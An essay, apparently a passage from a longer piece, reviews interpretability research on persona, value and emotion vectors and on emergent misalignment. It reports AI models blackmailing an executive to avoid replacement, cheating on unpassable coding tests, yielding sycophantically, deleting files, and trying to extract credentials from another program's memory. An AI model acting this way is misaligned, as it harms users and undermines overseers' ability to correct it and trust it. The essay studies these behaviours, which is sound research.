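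The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main ways researchers can use a trait's vector. They can read it to monitor the trait, or steer with it to strengthen or suppress the trait. The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" human personality dimensions (such as extraversion), and combined them with simple arithmetic.

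Chen and colleagues focused on three traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two open models with seven and eight billion weights. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on various kinds of flawed data, and found that the shift along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the trait (0.76 to 0.97). This correlation is good evidence that the vectors track something that matters for behaviour. The existence of a vector is not evidence by itself, because subtracting one average from another always gives a vector, even for a trait the model has no consistent tendency to show.

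*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used role-play to look for individual neurons linked to values. The values came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which groups basic human values into four broad dimensions, including conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and openness to change. The researchers gave the model a description of someone who holds a value or its opposite, and asked it to answer questions about everyday dilemmas as that person. They then compared how often each neuron had a positive total activation in the two cases, and counted it as a "value neuron" if the rates differed by at least 3 percentage points. For example, a neuron that was active on 54% of the prompts about conservation and 50% of the opposite prompts would qualify.

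By this standard, at most 57 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B (fewer than 0.4%) were value neurons. To push the model towards a value, Su and colleagues amplified the neurons associated with it and removed any positive activation from neurons associated with its opposite. Another language model rated how strongly the answers expressed the value on a scale from 1 to 5. Editing between 10 and 50 neurons raised the scores steadily, while editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

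So the neurons affect which values the answers express. But it is unknown how they affect what the model does when it is not answering questions about values, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect on factual accuracy or reasoning. The value dimensions also overlap. "Enjoying life" belongs to both openness to change and self-enhancement, so one neuron could count towards both.

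A language model may also use different components when it plays a person with a value than when it acts on that value without being told to. Components identified during role-play could then be a poor guide to how the model behaves otherwise. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the answers a model gives without any instruction about values with its answers to the same questions after it is told to prioritise a particular value.

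### A narrow lesson that changed everything else

Emergent misalignment gives better evidence, because the disposition appears without anyone asking the model to play a part. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave a user code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48 chosen in advance. When the training data presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

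Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 features that seemed most promising, and steered the model with each of them to identify the ten that most strongly influenced misalignment.

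The most effective of the ten features is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because strengthening them makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also say other malicious things, so the model's behavior gets worse on unrelated subjects too.

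But the toxic persona feature does not account for all misaligned behaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models fine-tuned on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the pattern that any single feature produced. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports an "assistant persona" feature that became *less* active in misaligned models. Strengthening it reduced their misalignment score to below 1%. Researchers can therefore restore good behaviour through at least two features, by subtracting the toxic persona or adding the assistant persona.

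Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, uses something the model already contains. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answer to read after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answer was identical, any differences in the activations had to come from the introductions. Nadaf summarised these differences as a small set of directions for each of four subjects. The four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

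Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared persona directions from its activations at every step. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed instead. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%, while its answers remained coherent.

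Two of Nadaf's other results complicate what looks like excellent evidence that a few directions encode a disposition. First, the model that trained without the directions also failed to learn to give bad advice in the original subject, where its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from learning the behavior at all, which would also prevent any spread to other subjects. Second, removing the directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. The directions seem to matter much more for acquiring the disposition than for expressing it, just as an allele that acts in the embryo may matter little in the adult.

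How researchers suppress a trait during training also affects the result. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model, in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction. Chen and colleagues had found that adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning made the model acquire less of that trait, because the vector already supplied the change that the training data would otherwise have produced.

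Misalignment also varies widely between questions. In Nadaf's misaligned model, the rate was zero on some questions and nearly half on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found the same unevenness and could partly predict a model's score on a question from the activations the question produced before the narrow fine-tuning. Whether the model misbehaves therefore depends on both how it already represented the question and what the fine-tuning added.

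### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling it, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary a lot in emotionally neutral text.

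The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the prompts mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain and differed only in the number of milligrams. The activity of the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The "desperate" vector became more active when the model had used up much of the text allowance for an unfinished task.

In one experiment, the model handled email at a fictional company. It learned from the messages that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. Subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no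 honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they added it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "calm" vector also made the model more sycophantic, which here meant giving in to users who were wrong. Adding "happy" or "loving" had the same effect. Subtracting these vectors made the model less sycophantic but unnecessarily harsh. The effect of "angry" on blackmail depended on how much was added. A little increased blackmail, while a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer threaten the executive with exposure.

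The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood, and the model uses much the same vectors for the user, itself and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the functional comparison. It argues that human emotions do not each have a uniform neural signature, so finding a separate, consistent vector for every emotion makes the model less like a human brain. It also argues that the vectors change the model's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals.

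### What a feature's name leaves out

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows that naming a feature after the text that activates it can be misleading. Earlier versions of the model sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task. In one case, a user asked for a code change that required a digital signature, but the model didn't have access to the credentials. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

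Strengthening the feature strongly suppressed the search for credentials, although one might expect from the label that it would make the model take more risks. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but in this case the model never considered reading the memory and pursued the task by ordinary means.

In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature of this kind made the bad action more common, and strengthening it further made the action rarer. Anthropic suggests that such features make the idea of a forbidden act more prominent, which can lead the model to do it, but also have a negative association that can trigger a refusal. Suppose that adding an amount x of the feature raises the score for the act by 2x through prominence and, when x is positive, lowers it by x² through the negative association.

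| Amount of the feature added | Effect of the idea | Effect of the negative association | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | +6 | −9 | −3 |

A researcher who tested only x = 1 would conclude that the feature promotes the act, and one who tested only x = 3 would conclude that it prevents the act. Testing several strengths in both directions would reveal the pattern. Anthropic bases the negative association on the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature, which are all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity is modest, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical.

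The label accurately describes when the feature is active, but not how it affects the model's behaviour. Calling BRCA1 the "gene for breast cancer" has the same problem. A feature can also be active for reasons unrelated to the model's own conduct. When Anthropic monitored the model's activations during training for signs of deception and other problems, it had to discard cases in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about them.

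The system card also reports that adding vectors for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", surprisingly made destructive actions more common. Anthropic collected real sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made destructive actions less common, as did persona vectors for being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist.

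These results seem to contradict the blackmail experiment, in which "calm" prevented the bad behaviour. The models and vectors were different, but the way the behaviour arises may matter more. Anthropic found that the model was less likely to act destructively when it stopped to think, and that the pleasant emotions reduced such thinking. Blackmail, by contrast, takes some planning, and the model reasoned at length before choosing it. An emotion that makes the model less agitated could plausibly prevent a desperate plan and still encourage a careless deletion. If so, whether such a vector makes the model safer depends on the behaviour in question.

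### Two cases scored

Kendler designed his tests for genes, and the first needs care when applied to steering. A person either has an allele or does not, but researchers choose how much of a vector to add, so they can often get a larger odds ratio by adding more. Kendler also required that a gene's effect hold in all known environments, whereas most experiments on models cover only a few kinds of prompt. The comparison below applies the tests to Huntington's disease, to the persona directions in Nadaf's model as a cause of broad misalignment, and to the "desperate" vector as a cause of blackmail.

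| Test | Huntington's gene | Persona directions and misalignment | "Desperate" vector and blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Passes | Passes during training, weak afterwards | Moderate |
| Specificity | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Independence of circumstances | Passes | Mixed | Fails |
| Causal closeness | Largely passes | Fails so far | Fails |
| Right level | Passes | Largely passes | Fails |

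For the persona directions, the odds ratio is infinite during training, because the rate of misalignment falls from 27.7% to exactly zero without them. Removing them afterwards cuts the rate by about a third, to roughly 18%, which gives an odds ratio of only about 1.8. That is just above the range Kendler found for psychiatric genes. For the "desperate" vector, the increase from 22% to 72% gives

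(0.72/0.28) ÷ (0.22/0.78) ≈ 9

which is in the range Kendler calls moderate (3 to 10), close to the strongest genetic result for alcoholism that Kendler cites.

Both cases fail the test of specificity, because each component affects more than one behaviour and each behaviour appears to depend on more than one component. Removing the persona directions during training also removed the narrow behaviour that Nadaf was trying to teach, and the work on GPT-4o suggests that several other features can control misalignment as well. The "desperate" vector affects cheating and harshness as well as blackmail, and subtracting "calm" produces nearly as much blackmail as adding "desperate".

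Removing the persona directions during training eliminated misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions, which is some evidence that their effect holds across circumstances. But Nadaf tested only one model, and the result depended heavily on when the directions were removed. That model also did not show an effect that had defined emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, since in Nadaf's runs code presented as educational caused at least as much misalignment as insecure code. The blackmail result comes from one kind of scenario and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finished version never blackmailed anyone in that scenario, because it was too likely to recognise it as a test.

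Neither path from component to behaviour is short or well understood. Wang and colleagues say that explaining how their features interact to produce behaviour may require circuit-level work. The blackmail case is more complicated because the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts, and each sentence can influence the next. In that respect the vector is much like Kendler's hydraulic cable.

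The persona directions do best on the level of explanation. Kendler imagines one scientist who reports that a gene increases skydiving, speeding and casual sex, and another who reports that it increases sensation-seeking. The second description is better because it also predicts that the gene will be linked to drug use. Similarly, "a reckless or malicious character" predicts what a model will do on subjects outside its training data, while "writes insecure code" does not. By the same reasoning, calling the "desperate" vector a vector for blackmail would be a mistake, like calling the gene for perfect pitch a gene for liking Mozart. "Desperation" describes the vector much better because it also covers the cheating and the reaction to an almost exhausted text allowance.

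### A useful handle, and a value

A component can be useful without passing these tests. The activation of the toxic persona feature, for example, separated all the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from all the aligned ones. It also gave early warning of misalignment. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Their scores rose as the share of bad data increased. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

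Anthropic found that the effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during later training. A steering vector that made one version more careful might do something else in the next, so its effects need regular checking. It was sometimes easier to explain an unwanted behavior by searching the training data for examples that had rewarded it than by looking for an internal cause.

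The stronger claim, that a direction encodes a *value*, is hard to establish because a value affects behavior across many situations, while an experiment samples only a few. Suppose a model behaves well in 999 out of 1,000 kinds of situation and very badly in the other one. A test with 44 prompts, the number in Wang and colleagues' main test, would have about a 96% chance of missing the bad kind even if the researchers could draw situations at random. They can't, because they have to think of the situations first. A direction that controls the answers to all 44 prompts could have no effect, or the opposite effect, in the kind of situation where the model behaves badly.

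Holding a value also involves giving something up for it. A model that values honesty should tell the truth even when a lie would please the user or let the model finish its task. The "calm" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks but more likely to yield to a user who was wrong. A researcher who had tested only the coding tasks might have called it an honesty vector.

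We attribute values to people after seeing only a small part of their lives, so one could object that this standard is too strict. But we also revise our opinion of people when we see them under pressure, and we don't usually claim to have found the part of their brain responsible. A model's disposition to be honest could be real and stable even if no single direction encodes it, just as height is a real trait although no single gene determines it.

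Further tests could provide much stronger support for the claim that a direction encodes a trait. Nadaf fixed the persona directions before training any of the misaligned models, which ruled out choosing the directions to fit the result. Researchers could also fix a candidate direction for honesty and have other people devise the tests, including some in which honesty has disadvantages and some in which the model acts rather than answers questions. They would then predict the results of strengthening or removing the direction in each case, as Hu and colleagues recommend. If most of the predictions came true in situations that nobody had used to find the direction, researchers could reasonably say that it accounts for much of the model's honesty. A few unexpected results, like the "unsafe and risky code" feature, would show which part of the description was wrong.
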